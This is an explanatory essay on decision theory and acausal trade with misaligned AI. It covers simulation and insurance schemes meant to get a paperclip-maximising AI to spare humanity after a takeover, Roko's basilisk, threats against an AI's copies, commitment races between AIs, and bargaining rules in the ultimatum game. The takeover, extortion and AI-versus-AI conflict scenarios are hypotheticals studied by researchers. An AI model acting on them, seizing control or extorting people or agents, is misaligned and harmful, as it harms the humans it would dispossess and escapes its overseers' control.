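He also conceded a point that does belong to decision theory. A paperclip maximiser that adds up paperclips across all worlds can choose a policy by how many paperclips it yields, without asking which world it is in. If it is real and the simulators reward only corkscrew maximisers, a policy of giving up planets yields it nothing. But suppose there are equal numbers of real and simulated AIs, and sixteen possible goals are equally common in each group. For each goal, AIs that follow this policy lose one planet whenever a real AI has that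 goal and gain ten whenever a simulated one does. They all gain more than they lose, even if the simulators never copy a particular real AI.

This argument assumes that a real AI's choice logically depends on the choices of simulated AIs with the same goal, which is a premise of LDT. It also assumes that the real AIs, as a group, have similar goals to the simulated ones. Soares accepted the trade only if the AIs can't predict any difference between the goals that physics produces and the goals that simulators choose. If simulators mostly picked AIs that wanted corkscrews, a paperclip maximiser would have less reason to accept the trade.

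Soares still held his view of what would happen in practice. He thought that simulators who wait for a real alien species to build a misaligned AI gain nothing by hiding from it. They could approach the AI openly and offer two stars for a recorded copy of its creators, one in exchange for the copy and one for the creators to live on. If AIs expected such offers, they would have a reason to keep copies. Soares calls this "sale to local aliens" and expects the results to be weird more often than nice, since many aliens might want humans for reasons of their own.

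Matolcsi would still run some simulations that don't depend on finding real aliens. If AIs knew that civilisations did this, humans would have some protection even from an AI that found no friendly aliens within its reach.

Later, dxu objected that Soares had conceded too much. The simulators can run only a tiny fraction of the 2^N candidates, so most candidates never exist anywhere. An ideal reasoner could, in effect, search all the branches for places that match its observations exactly. On the real Earth, it would find the Earth and almost certainly no matching simulation, and correctly conclude that it was real. But dxu admitted that this requires telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do.

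Soares partly agreed. He said the argument shows how hard it would be to fool a superintelligence about where it is, even for superintelligent simulators. The simulators could interfere with its internal checks, but that would make it harder to trade with. If they can't fool it, they can get much less from it in trade. Soares thought this hardly mattered, because they could still trade with real aliens.

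Matolcsi's plan doesn't need to fool an ideal reasoner, because it asks the AI to commit itself while it is still young.

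## An insurance pool among civilisations

Matolcsi's simulation offer relies on humans aligning their AI somewhere, because only those humans would have planets to give away. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that a much larger group could make the offer. Any species that builds AI faces much the same danger, so species could insure each other. Those that kept control of their AI would compensate the misaligned AIs of those that didn't, in return for sparing the species that built them. The members would never be in contact, but each would join because membership looks like a good deal before it knows its own fate.

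### What the pool would pay

Greenblatt's simplest case has three inhabited planets. Each species has a 50% chance of losing control to its AI, independently of the others, and would give as much as a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. A deal lowers each species' chance of dying from 50% to 12.5% (½ × ½ × ½), because they die only if all three lose control. Species that keep control don't help one that would have refused to contribute, so each has a reason to be willing.

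Soares restated the deal with gloomier numbers. Suppose that each winner spends a millionth of its resources on the pool, and that only one member in a thousand wins. That leaves about a billionth of a universe to pay the AI of each losing species. Suppose also that the AI charges a thousand times what it spends on its humans, to make up for the distance, the cost of arranging the deal and the other offers it could accept. The humans' share is then

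10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹²

or a trillionth of the universe. By Soares's estimate of the size of a star system, that is about a trillion of them.

Leaving people on Earth might still lose the AI more than a trillionth of the universe, because it could delay the AI's expansion. On Matolcsi's figures, a year's delay loses between 200 and 10,000 times that much. To compensate for that at the same ratio, each winner would have to give up between one part in 5,000 and one part in a hundred. A trillionth would be more than enough if the AI moved people elsewhere or stored recordings of their brains, but most people want a better outcome than either of those.

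### Paying after the coin has landed

Soares objected that the species wouldn't stay at 50%. A competent species could find out by thinking a little harder that it was almost certain to win, and it would then have no use for insurance. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. People may give the smoker money, but nobody will join an insurance pool with him. The smoker might argue that they would have joined before anybody knew who had a tumour, but they can answer that they never smoked.

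Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten. He imagined a selfish society in which every child has a one in ten chance of growing up to own a galaxy. A child who promises to give up a millionth of the galaxy if they get one receives excellent health insurance if they don't. Many people would accept, and real people try to buy life insurance while they are young and healthy. Greenblatt blamed the lack of broader schemes on irrationality, legal problems and the tendency of insurance to attract those most likely to claim.

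He saw the pool as a case of the counterfactual mugging, in which an updateless agent hands over $100 after a coin lands heads because she would have received $10,000 on tails. A species that discovers it was always going to win is like the agent who has seen heads, and if it is updateless, it still contributes to the pool.

A coin toss is a poor model of a species' fate, though, because that fate depends partly on logical facts, such as how hard it is to align an AI. Greenblatt therefore replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose a predictor that hasn't worked out the 20th decimal place makes the same offer, with "even" in place of heads and "odd" in place of tails. Until the agent learns the digit, each seems equally likely, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950 as before. She then looks it up and finds that it is 6, the equivalent of heads.

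Tails could have come up, and on the many-worlds view it did in some branches, but the 20th decimal place of pi could never have been odd. If she pays, she does so for the sake of a world with different arithmetic, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of such logical counterfactuals. It is also unclear how far back an updateless agent should go. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has asked whether it should go back to when it first thought about these arguments, to a state in which it didn't know its own values, or even to one in which it didn't know basic arithmetic.

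Soares pointed out that the agent can beat a careless predictor. Whenever it tells her that the digit is even, she checks. If the digit is odd, she must exist only in the predictor's reasoning, so she agrees to pay and the real agent collects $10,000. If the digit is even, she refuses and loses nothing. A careful predictor would therefore pay only if her decision doesn't depend on the digit, even if she knows it.

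On this view, the predictor is offering the agent something in return for not using a fact. She should work out, without relying on that fact, whether the offer is good enough. It may well be if the fact is a late digit of pi, unless the predictor picked that digit because it knew she would lose. But Soares thinks she should reject any offer that requires her to ignore something closely tied to her basic ability to reason. He admits that nobody has a good account of which logical facts a piece of reasoning depends on.

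### A contract that is void if read closely

Soares thinks a civilisation shouldn't agree to ignore its own competence. Members of the pool would give up a millionth of their resources in return for help if they lose, but they must join for reasons that aren't especially clever and don't depend on how competent they are. Soares compares this to a contract that becomes void if anybody reads the fine print. He expects competent civilisations to suspect that the other members want to fleece them, and he thinks they would be right about us, since we are trying to "wish ourselves into a healthier insurance-pool".

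Competent civilisations would also find better ways to spend their insurance budget. Such a civilisation might contain a few rogues with a small chance of launching an AI too early. The civilisation could work out fairly precisely what that AI would want and offer to trade with it, which would be far easier than finding out what an alien species' AI wants. If the civilisation simply wanted to help the dead, it could recreate a lost civilisation on its own territory without trading with an AI.

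Greenblatt answered that the pool could consist only of civilisations that look about as competent as ours. He took Soares's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover to be about 85%. Even if these civilisations tend to win or lose together, he thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of them would lose, and one winner in a thousand should be enough to insure the rest. His own estimate of the chance of takeover was about 35%, and he guessed that even in the worst tenth of cases, 30% of such civilisations would win.

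On Soares's numbers, humanity has about a 15% chance of being one of the contributors. We don't know whether we will be giving help or needing it, so we are not simply asking a safer civilisation for a favour.

This is a good answer to the charge of fleecing, but it leaves out the civilisations most likely to win, so the pool has fewer resources. The boundary is also arbitrary, as Greenblatt conceded, because he defined the group by how competent its members seem to Soares. A member that later learns it was bound to win still has to decide whether to ignore that fact, just as the agent must decide whether to ignore the 6.

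Greenblatt wasn't urging anyone to adopt this particular scheme. He said people don't have to work out the details now, because the deal depends on what they would choose if they won. He thought future humans could probably find some version that worked if they cared enough about not dying, since survival takes so few resources.

### Why no promise is needed

This talk of deals made in ignorance led Soares to correct what he considers a common misreading of LDT, that it is about keeping commitments an agent made, or would have made, before she knew certain facts. Soares says he would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He needs no earlier promise, because his way of evaluating counterfactuals gives the right answer whenever he uses it.

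Greenblatt agreed with this account of the theory. He talks about "things you would have committed to" because that is easier to reason about and easier for others to follow.

The simplification usually gives the right answer, but it can suggest that a civilisation that never promised anything is free to keep everything. It also makes paying look like obedience to one's past self. Wei Dai objected to Matolcsi that a vow made today can't bind people in a million years. This is a strong objection to relying on an actual vow, but a weaker one if those people see a reason to pay when the time comes. Greenblatt thought an advance commitment would help only under narrow conditions, mainly for an EDT agent that cares less about other universes than about its own. An updateless agent would pay anyway, and a CDT agent wouldn't try to influence aliens by committing.

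Soares expects some competent civilisations to make payments like these. They would look for points where their own history could have gone wrong and pay whoever could rescue those branches, because nothing in their counterfactuals marks one branch as the real one. So he accepts this kind of insurance when most branches win and a few lose, but doubts that it works when a few winners must pay for an enormous number of losers.

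### A 20% chance and a 2⁻⁷⁵ share

Winners might be far rarer than people's estimates suggest. Soares pointed out that someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without believing that 20% of the quantum branches starting from today will succeed. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and we don't know which, we would put the chance of heads at 50%, yet every toss would land the same way.

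Soares suspects that facts such as how hard alignment is and how governments will respond to the danger nearly fix humanity's fate across branches. If so, a 20% chance of success means roughly a 20% chance that almost every branch succeeds and an 80% chance that almost every branch fails, leaving hardly anyone to contribute to the pool.

Suppose a losing world was 75 lucky quantum events away from winning, each with even odds. The winning branches then have a branch weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one part in 4 × 10²². If the AI places equal value on matter in every branch, the winners could hardly get the losers a single star, even by trading away everything they own. Soares chose 75 because that is roughly where the trade becomes impossible, not as an estimate of the real share. His own estimate of the size of a star system would put the limit nearer 80. He guessed that the real share was far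 smaller if the winners had to be people whom the losers would regard as themselves.

The share of branches that survive depends on when they separated from ours. Once self-replicating factories are closing in on people, practically no branch of their future is safe. Fifty years earlier, small changes would have led to different people being born, and Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would then very likely be enough. But winners who separated from us that long ago have many more lost worlds to care about, and less reason to care about ours. People can also stop identifying with their other selves very quickly. Soares described a friend who tossed a quantum coin for a treat, lost, and was sad that a different person would get to eat it.

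Matolcsi found 2⁻⁷⁵ implausibly low even over five years, since a war over Taiwan, for example, could halt chip production. He also thought the figure was inconsistent with Soares's choice of career. If luck can barely change the odds, one person's work can't change them much either, and Soares would do more good by buying malaria bed nets.

Greenblatt put numbers on this argument. Suppose that if Soares had never been born, the chance of takeover would be one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) higher. A single quantum event about 35 years ago might have decided whether he was conceived, so that event could have changed the chance by that much. Ten events in the past decade might have decided whether he fell ill and lost a week's work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, so losing one would change the chance by about 10⁻¹³, which is still billions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

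Greenblatt acknowledged that the calculation was messy, because it averages over worlds where Soares's work is useful and worlds where it is useless. The whole effect might come from worlds where the outcome is close. Soares had been talking about worlds that are bound to lose, and he replied that he works for the sake of the others. He would do the same in a deterministic universe, as long as he didn't know how it would turn out.

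So the argument from his career doesn't refute him. A share of 10⁻¹⁰ also wouldn't help the losers much. Even if the winners gave away everything, it wouldn't cover Matolcsi's lowest estimate of the loss from a year's delay.

The figures of 20% and 2⁻⁷⁵ can both be right, depending on whether payers take into account the facts that doomed a civilisation. Payers who do will use the branch weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, while those who ignore these facts, as an agent might ignore a digit of pi, will use the 20% that people could have estimated beforehand.

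### Members who fail together and rival buyers

Insurance works badly when one disaster can hit all the customers at once, such as a flood in a valley where they all live. If Greenblatt's three species always shared the same fate, each would still have a 50% chance of dying and the pool would be worthless. Soares thinks failures could be almost this closely linked. Much of his pessimism comes from the possibility that alignment is manageable for a civilisation like dath ilan, a far more competent world from Yudkowsky's fiction, but far beyond Earth's abilities. In that case, pooling with aliens who look as doomed as we do would be little better than pooling with every branch of human history from the last 12,000 years.

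Greenblatt's scheme can work despite a good deal of correlation between members' outcomes, because it needs only one member in a thousand to succeed, but it fails if every member fails at the same problem.

Matolcsi said that if he rewrote his post, he would emphasise this kind of insurance more. He would extend it to the size of each civilisation's universe, which young civilisations may not know either. Those that won and found themselves in large universes would use some of their resources to help those in smaller ones. But a civilisation that learned it had the largest universe could no longer hope for help from a larger one, so it would have to ignore that discovery too, or help out of charity.

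The pool must also compete with other buyers for the AI's cooperation, such as nearby aliens who want recordings of human minds. Its members might buy the wrong thing. Soares imagines aliens who pay for every human to have freedom and a budget of wishes, an arrangement many humans might not survive. The AI could also deliver only part of what they paid for, by tossing quantum coins and giving humanity a future in a tiny fraction of branches.

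Soares expected sales to nearby aliens, or help from civilisations that are simply kind, to matter far more than insurance. Greenblatt writes in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90% probably shouldn't change what most people do about AI now, and this point applies here too.

Matolcsi thought our willingness to contribute would help save us, because the winners' decisions are linked to ours. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the firefighter may reason a little alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for a civilisation like dath ilan, but not for winners who are genetic copies of people alive today.

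Under LDT, this matters more than who gets the credit, because if the winners would rescue us whatever we would have done in their place, the rescue is charity and our policy doesn't affect it. Soares later conceded that the share of aliens who would help out of obligation is "not vanishingly small".

### A successor AI as the trading partner

In the discussion of *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, James Faville pointed out that people alive today can't make this trade, because they can't make their choices depend on those of aliens and can't rescue anybody. An aligned AI built by humans would have to act for them. If humanity loses, that AI never exists, so the other members have to work out what it would have done.

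This gives the pool a better answer to Soares's complaint about the contract. An aligned AI can reason well without using the fact that its makers were competent enough to build it, though people may be unable to set aside their own competence without damaging their reasoning. Faville suggests that traders could use every physical fact about a civilisation's history up to roughly the present, and leave out only some of the logical facts that determine what kind of AI such a history leads to. Ignoring competence would then be much like ignoring a digit of pi. On Soares's estimate of takeover, the weight that traders give to our successor would be closer to 15% than to 2⁻⁷⁵.

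Faville also thinks an updateless AI would often trade with agents that turn out not to exist. It would sometimes waste resources, but it would have more partners and could pick the best bargains. Our successor would offer far more than the usual amount in exchange for keeping people alive, so its partners would have resources left over for other trades. If so, the pool doesn't have to compete so hard with other buyers. Partners seeking insurance for themselves want a good outcome in the real world, so they may be more cautious and may prefer to deal with agents known to exist.

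Faville guessed that, if misaligned AI takes over and nothing requiring fewer resources saves humanity, there is a 30% chance that some insurance trade saves it to a substantial extent. He wasn't sure how many misaligned AIs would be updateless, and he saw several other ways the trade could fail.

### Cooperation without modelling each partner

Faville put the chance of survival through something like "evidential cooperation in large worlds" (ECL) at a further 15%. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". If the universe is large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do, our decision to help others is evidence that many of them decide the same way. Members of the insurance pool have to find a lost civilisation and work out whether it would have contributed, but ECL doesn't require us to identify the other agents or simulate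 their thoughts.

Large numbers can make up for weak evidence. In the earlier trade between T and S, helping cost 1 unit and gave the other side 5, so T's policy had to raise the chance of S's help by more than 0.2. Now suppose there are n agents with T's values and n with S's, and they care about what exists anywhere in the universe. If one of them cooperates, let the chance that each of the others cooperates rise by δ. For an agent with T's values, the net gain from cooperating is

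5δn − δ(n − 1) − 1

The first term is what the agents with S's values provide. The second is what the others with T's values give up, and the final 1 is the agent's own sacrifice. If δ is only 0.001, cooperating is worthwhile once n reaches 250.

An agent can help distant partners only if they care about what happens in its region. It can make green triangles for partners who want them to exist anywhere, but it can't help partners who want to eat ice cream themselves. Distant agents also have very different options, so it may be unclear what counts as cooperating. One proposal is that each agent should adopt a general policy of promoting the combined values of everyone who cooperates. Supporters of ECL hope that many agents would find this policy natural, but they acknowledge unpublished work arguing that the differences between agents are large enough to make ECL irrelevant.

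ECL fits EDT most easily, because EDT counts anything that the agent's choice is evidence for. An FDT agent would also need the other agents' decisions to depend logically on its own, and FDT doesn't define how far this dependence extends beyond exact copies. Some people who doubt EDT would still take the large numbers seriously. William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that someone with only a little confidence in EDT should often act as EDT recommends, because so much more is at stake if EDT is right. Even some supporters of ECL are uncomfortable with applying that argument to someone who is nearly certain of CDT.

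A misaligned AI that accepted ECL would give some weight to the values of other cooperators, perhaps including aligned AIs in worlds that humans won. It might then spare people without an offer from anyone in particular. But its decision would have to be good evidence about the decisions of agents that want humans to survive. A paperclip maximiser may resemble other misaligned AIs much more closely, and cooperating with them alone would give it no reason to spare anyone.

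## Threats and unfair offers across a distance

The bargains so far all involve a promised reward. But an agent that acts to earn a reward from someone it can never meet might also act to avoid a punishment. The best-known argument about such threats concerns a future AI and the people who lived before it.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument against building an AI that would do whatever humanity would want after careful reflection, a goal Yudkowsky had proposed. As LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* entry recounts it, the argument goes roughly like this:

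1. Such an AI could do enormous good, so it would want to exist as soon as possible.
2. People today could help by giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction.
3. They would give more if they expected the AI to punish everyone who knew of the risk and gave less than their whole disposable income.
4. An AI that follows LDT can keep to a policy even when it is too late for the policy to cause anything useful, just as the hitchhiker pays once she is safe in the city. So it would adopt this policy and carry out the punishments.

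Roko thought the AI would mainly target people who had considered the argument, because they could best predict its behavior. Reading the post would then itself be dangerous, so people named the idea after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

The fourth step fails. By the time the AI exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing them would use up resources, so a CDT agent wouldn't do it. An LDT agent would punish them only if their donations had depended on whether it would. The driver could read the hitchhiker accurately, so her rescue did depend on whether she would pay. But a frightened donor in 2010 can't examine an AI that nobody has built. She is reacting to a story about one, and she would give just as much if the real AI were never going to punish anybody.

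Yudkowsky made much the same point on Reddit in 2014. He granted that the most obvious objection, that a punishment can't change the past, relies on CDT, and that his own decision theory calls it into question. But he argued that a blackmailing AI would want people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out, much as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would want her partner to trust her so that she can defect. The victim would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to be sure it wasn't bluffing. Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become such a victim even on purpose.

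In 2010 he had called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. Many outsiders concluded that he believed the argument. He later said he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, but had feared that somebody might find a related one that worked, and saw no benefit in exposing readers to it. His original comment partly supports this. In it he told people not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive, which sounds like real alarm, but he also doubted that anyone knew enough to do so. The ban made the idea famous and left critics of the site to explain it, although LessWrong's users had generally rejected it.

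### Threatening the AI instead

A threat, in the technical sense, is a conditional promise to harm both parties, made only because it may change the other party's behaviour. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives the example of two enemies who share a secret. One sets up a program that will publish it, badly harming them both, unless the other pays 10 Bitcoins. A CDT agent pays, because publication would be worse than losing the money.

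Soares considered a plan in which humans make the threat. Suppose a misaligned AI cares only about keeping its reward signal at its maximum of 1. Humans vow that, in the few worlds where they survive, they will run vast numbers of copies of the AI and give those copies a reward of 0 if the AI refuses to share the universe. Since humans would then be running most of its copies, the AI seems to do better by sharing.

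Soares expects the agent to refuse. If it is the kind of agent that gives in, people will threaten it, and he estimates that its copies will get a reward of about 0.5 on average. If it is known to refuse, nobody has a reason to make the copies, so it most likely exists only once and gets a reward of 1.

The same comparison applies to any threat. Suppose that giving in costs the victim d, and that the harm she suffers if she refuses costs her h. Let t₁ be the chance that someone threatens her if her policy is to give in, and t₀ the chance if her policy is to refuse. Refusing is better when

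t₀ × h < t₁ × d

If publishing the secret would be as bad for the victim as losing 50 Bitcoins, she should refuse to pay 10 as long as her policy prevents more than 80% of such threats. It may well do so, because a blackmailer gains nothing from threatening a known refuser and loses something by carrying out the threat. A CDT agent can also adopt this policy if she does so before potential blackmailers find out what she is like. LDT also gives a victim a reason to refuse after the threat has arrived, even if she made no earlier commitment.

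The humans in Soares's example might reply that the threat is still worth trying because it might work. Soares thinks this reason undermines the threat. To influence the AI, they would have to be able to tell that it refuses, and then spend resources on hurting its copies even though the threat had achieved nothing. People who threaten only because it might work have no reason to follow through once it has failed, and an AI that can predict them would predict this.

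But some people might go through with the threat out of spite. Soares answers that if people would mistreat the copies no matter what the AI did, the AI has no reason to share. This is true, but it doesn't cover people who would mistreat the copies if and only if the AI refused. For them, he argues instead that yielding would encourage others to turn themselves into equally stubborn threateners.

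### When refusing is a mistake

The common summary "LDT agents don't give in to threats" is wrong when the threatener ignores the victim's policy. In that case t₀ and t₁ are equal, and the inequality implies that the victim should give in whenever doing so is less bad for her than the threatened harm.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* page illustrates this with a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A farmer who rejected the harvest would just go hungry, because fields don't respond to anyone's policy. The page recommends a different response to a robot that somebody designed to make unfair demands. If agents can profit by turning themselves into such robots, giving in to one will produce more of them.

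So the same stubborn behaviour may call for opposite responses, depending on where it came from. Soares accepts that an LDT agent could yield to someone foolish enough to carry out useless threats, provided nobody else could profit by imitating the fool. He strongly suspects that somebody always could. He is less certain about a species that evolved to punish refusal, though he points out that plenty of others might pretend to have evolved that way. An AI on Earth would have to estimate, among civilisations it has never observed, how many really evolved that way and how many are pretending.

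The formal versions of LDT don't guarantee refusal either. Arbital adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, "nuke", which costs both players $100 if either chooses it. Suppose a CDT agent moves first, and an LDT agent sees the move before replying. The LDT agent can threaten the first player by adopting a policy of defecting if she cooperates and nuking if she does anything else. The first player can predict this, so she cooperates and gets nothing, while the LDT agent gets $3.

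Now suppose the LDT agent faces a cleverer opponent that predicts its whole policy and nukes unless that policy is to cooperate unconditionally. Surrender has the best outcome of the available policies, so the LDT agent surrenders. According to Arbital, this violates the spirit of the theory. A sensible agent should accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore extortion, or at least refuse often enough that extortion isn't worthwhile. But nobody has derived such a "no-blackmail equilibrium" from the theory's basic rule. Yudkowsky called it obvious in 2010 but admitted that he couldn't yet prove it. The slogan therefore describes what its supporters want from a finished theory.

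### Telling a threat from an offer

An agent that refuses threats and accepts offers must be able to tell them apart. Harm is always relative to a baseline, and a natural baseline is what the other side would have done if it had no hope of influencing the agent. An owner who would rather keep his car than sell it for $5,000 isn't threatening a buyer when he turns down her bid. But if he smashes the car because she won't pay more, he is trying to influence her, or at least future buyers.

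This baseline is hard to apply to simulations. In the more demanding version of Matolcsi's plan, a simulated AI that harms people needlessly is less likely to survive than one that spares them, which looks like a punishment. But without the simulators, this copy of the AI would never have existed, so any chance of survival is a benefit by comparison.

Two agents with different baselines can each see the other as a bully. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), imagines two AIs that rewrite themselves to resist and severely punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable definitions of a fair deal: the first maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the second gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

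Suppose these AIs are dividing ten galaxies. One wants as many as possible, and the other has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 6⅔ galaxies and the second 3⅓, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If each AI insists on the rule that favours it, they demand 11⅔ galaxies between them. In Kokotajlo's story, they meet many years after rewriting themselves and are locked into all-out war, although each only meant to defend itself.

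### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo worries that agents have a reason to make such commitments quickly, even though the obvious advice is to think longer first. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it in time, but if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

The outcome of this race depends on who learns about whose commitment, so distant agents can take part without sharing a clock. An agent that thinks hard about a stranger's likely demands may discover that the stranger is committed to a harsh one, and then find that its own best reply is to accept. It can avoid this by fixing its own demand before it thinks about the stranger, when it knows very little. Becoming updateless is like making many such commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he couldn't bind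 himself to it. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't really commit to that either.

Distant agents could harm each other even though they can't fight a war. If one agent cares about what exists outside its own region, another can fill its region with things the first one hates. Kokotajlo fears that even an AI with good values might get into conflicts like this all over the multiverse, and that we would wish we had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

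Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet someone who seems committed. If an early commitment never gets anyone a better deal, there is no reason to race. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing what a solution should look like.

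In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that better decision theory doesn't rule out conflict. In a bargain, the two sides want different outcomes, like the programs that each held out for $60 of $100. If two updateless agents both ignore each other's demands to avoid losing bargaining power, they are again playing chicken without seeing each other's moves.

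Suppose two such agents must divide $10 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. Each thinks there is a chance x that the other will settle for whatever is left, and that otherwise it will insist on half. Demanding $5 is worth $5, and demanding $9 is worth $9 × x, which is more than $5 if x is above 5/9, or about 56%. If both put x at 60%, both demand $9 and get nothing. Each made the best choice given its beliefs, and LDT doesn't tell an agent what to believe about strangers.

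An LDT agent might object that it should ask for $5, because if the other agent reasons as it does, a demand of $9 will meet a demand of $9. That is correct for two copies, but DiGiovanni answers that agents can use the same decision theory without being copies. They may describe the problem differently, notice different evidence, take different shortcuts, or have learned to bargain among very different partners. An agent that expects others to back down also has a reason to make its demand independent of theirs. DiGiovanni does expect very capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, since moderate demands are safer, but he objects to treating this as guaranteed by decision theory.

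### Dividing ten dollars

Economists study unfair demands with the ultimatum game. In the one-round version used here, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 in whole dollars, and a responder either accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

A CDT responder accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and so does an EDT responder, who already knows what the offer is. A proposer who can predict this offers $1. If the responder follows LDT and a CDT proposer can predict her, she does best to reject everything below $9, and the proposer gives her $9. As with the nuke, LDT makes an agent very good at exploiting CDT agents, but does not by itself make the agent prefer equal shares.

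Two LDT agents can't both do this to each other. Yudkowsky suggests, though he has not derived it from the theory, that a responder who thinks $5 is fair should reject lower offers just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If she rejected every lower offer, two players who disagreed by a cent about what was fair would get nothing. If she accepted them all, the proposer would foresee it and offer $1.

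If the proposer offers $4, he keeps $6 when she accepts. She therefore accepts with a probability just under 5/6, which leaves him with slightly less than the $5 he could have had by being fair. One formula that does this for any offer q below $5 is

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

If the proposer offers $4 of the $10, the responder accepts with a probability p of about 83%. The proposer then gets $6 × 0.83 = $4.98 on average, and the responder gets $4 × 0.83 = $3.32. She loses much more than he does compared with an even split, but he has no reason to make the offer because he would get slightly more by offering $5.

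The table compares this rule with how often people accepted each offer in one experiment reported on the *Ultimatum Game* page.

| Offer | Accepted under the formula | Accepted by people | Proposer's average from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

People accept $4 at about the rate the formula gives, but they accept smaller offers at much lower rates than it gives. They are far more willing to accept $2 when they know the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more. They seem to respond to the proposer's choice as well as the amount, much as the farmer and the robot's victim should respond differently to the same small share.

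A harsh offer can be sensible if some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it with 90% probability, which earns him $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is soft and the proposer can't tell which, he earns more than $5 on average by offering everybody $3. Firm responders then get low offers because of the soft ones, so how firm an agent should be depends on the other responders.

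### When both sides want six dollars

The rule works smoothly if both sides have the same idea of what is fair. Suppose each sincerely believes she deserves $6. The proposer offers $4. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only $4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/6, which keeps the proposer's average below $4. More than a third of deals fail. On average, the proposer gets about $4, the responder gets about $2.67, and about $3.33 goes to waste. If each thought she deserved $7, the responder would accept less than 3/7 of the time, and more than 57% of deals would fail.

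The proposer could avoid all this by offering $6, but then anybody could gain a dollar by claiming to deserve it. Yudkowsky says that if someone demands $6 from him and he thinks $5 is fair, he offers the $6 with slightly less than 5/6 probability, so the demand earns slightly less on average than asking for $5 would.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he had already proposed a less wasteful method for players who can make more complicated deals. An agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than she considers fair. In his example, two players can get 12 each by cooperating for four rounds, or 8 each by defecting throughout. If one of them agrees to take 9 while her partner gets 14, everybody who can predict her will offer her that. But if her partner honestly believes that 11 for her and 13 for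 himself is fair, they can settle on 10 for her and 11 for him. Both do better than 8, and he still gets less than the 12 he would have got by accepting her idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which she doesn't feel exploited.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in reply that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. In the $10 game, two players who both want $6 would get $4 each and waste only $2. But a player's opinion about fairness would then affect only the other's share, so she could reduce that share without losing anything herself. Commenters pointed out that this encourages blackmail, and that even slight malice would upset the arrangement. Yudkowsky's version wastes more money, but a greedy player loses some of it too.

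### Strangers' ideas of fairness

Measuring gains in dollars makes these examples look easier than they are. A paperclip maximiser and a civilisation that values happy lives have no common unit for measuring their gains. We can multiply all of an agent's utilities by a thousand without changing anything it does, so "equal gains" has no fixed meaning here. Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal assumes that each side already has some definition of a fair deal but doesn't supply one, and he called the missing definition "magical".

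Distant agents can't haggle, watch how others divide things or pick up local customs, as neighbours can. Each would have to guess which rule the other considers fair and how firmly it will insist on it. An AI might not share the human preference for equal splits. If the guesses don't match, an acausal trade that would have benefited both sides never happens.

DiGiovanni calls demanding a fair share and rejecting unfair offers in proportion to how unfair they are the "Fair Policy". He thinks it solves the problem only if practically everyone adopts it, or if the other side adjusts its demand to ours. But people who follow the policy deliberately avoid adjusting their own demands so that they can't be exploited, and they can't be sure others won't do the same.

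He also describes how Yudkowsky's step-by-step compromises could break down. An aligned AI called Friendly proposes them to a misaligned one called Clippy, which expects Friendly to back down from any fight. If Clippy agrees, Friendly no longer has to fear a very costly conflict and may demand more, so Clippy declines. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove to Clippy what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which never happened.

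### Making failed bargains cheaper

Some researchers have set aside the search for a fair rule and are instead trying to make disagreement less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AIs, published an agenda for this in April 2026. In the agenda's main example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each discovers too late that the other has done the same.

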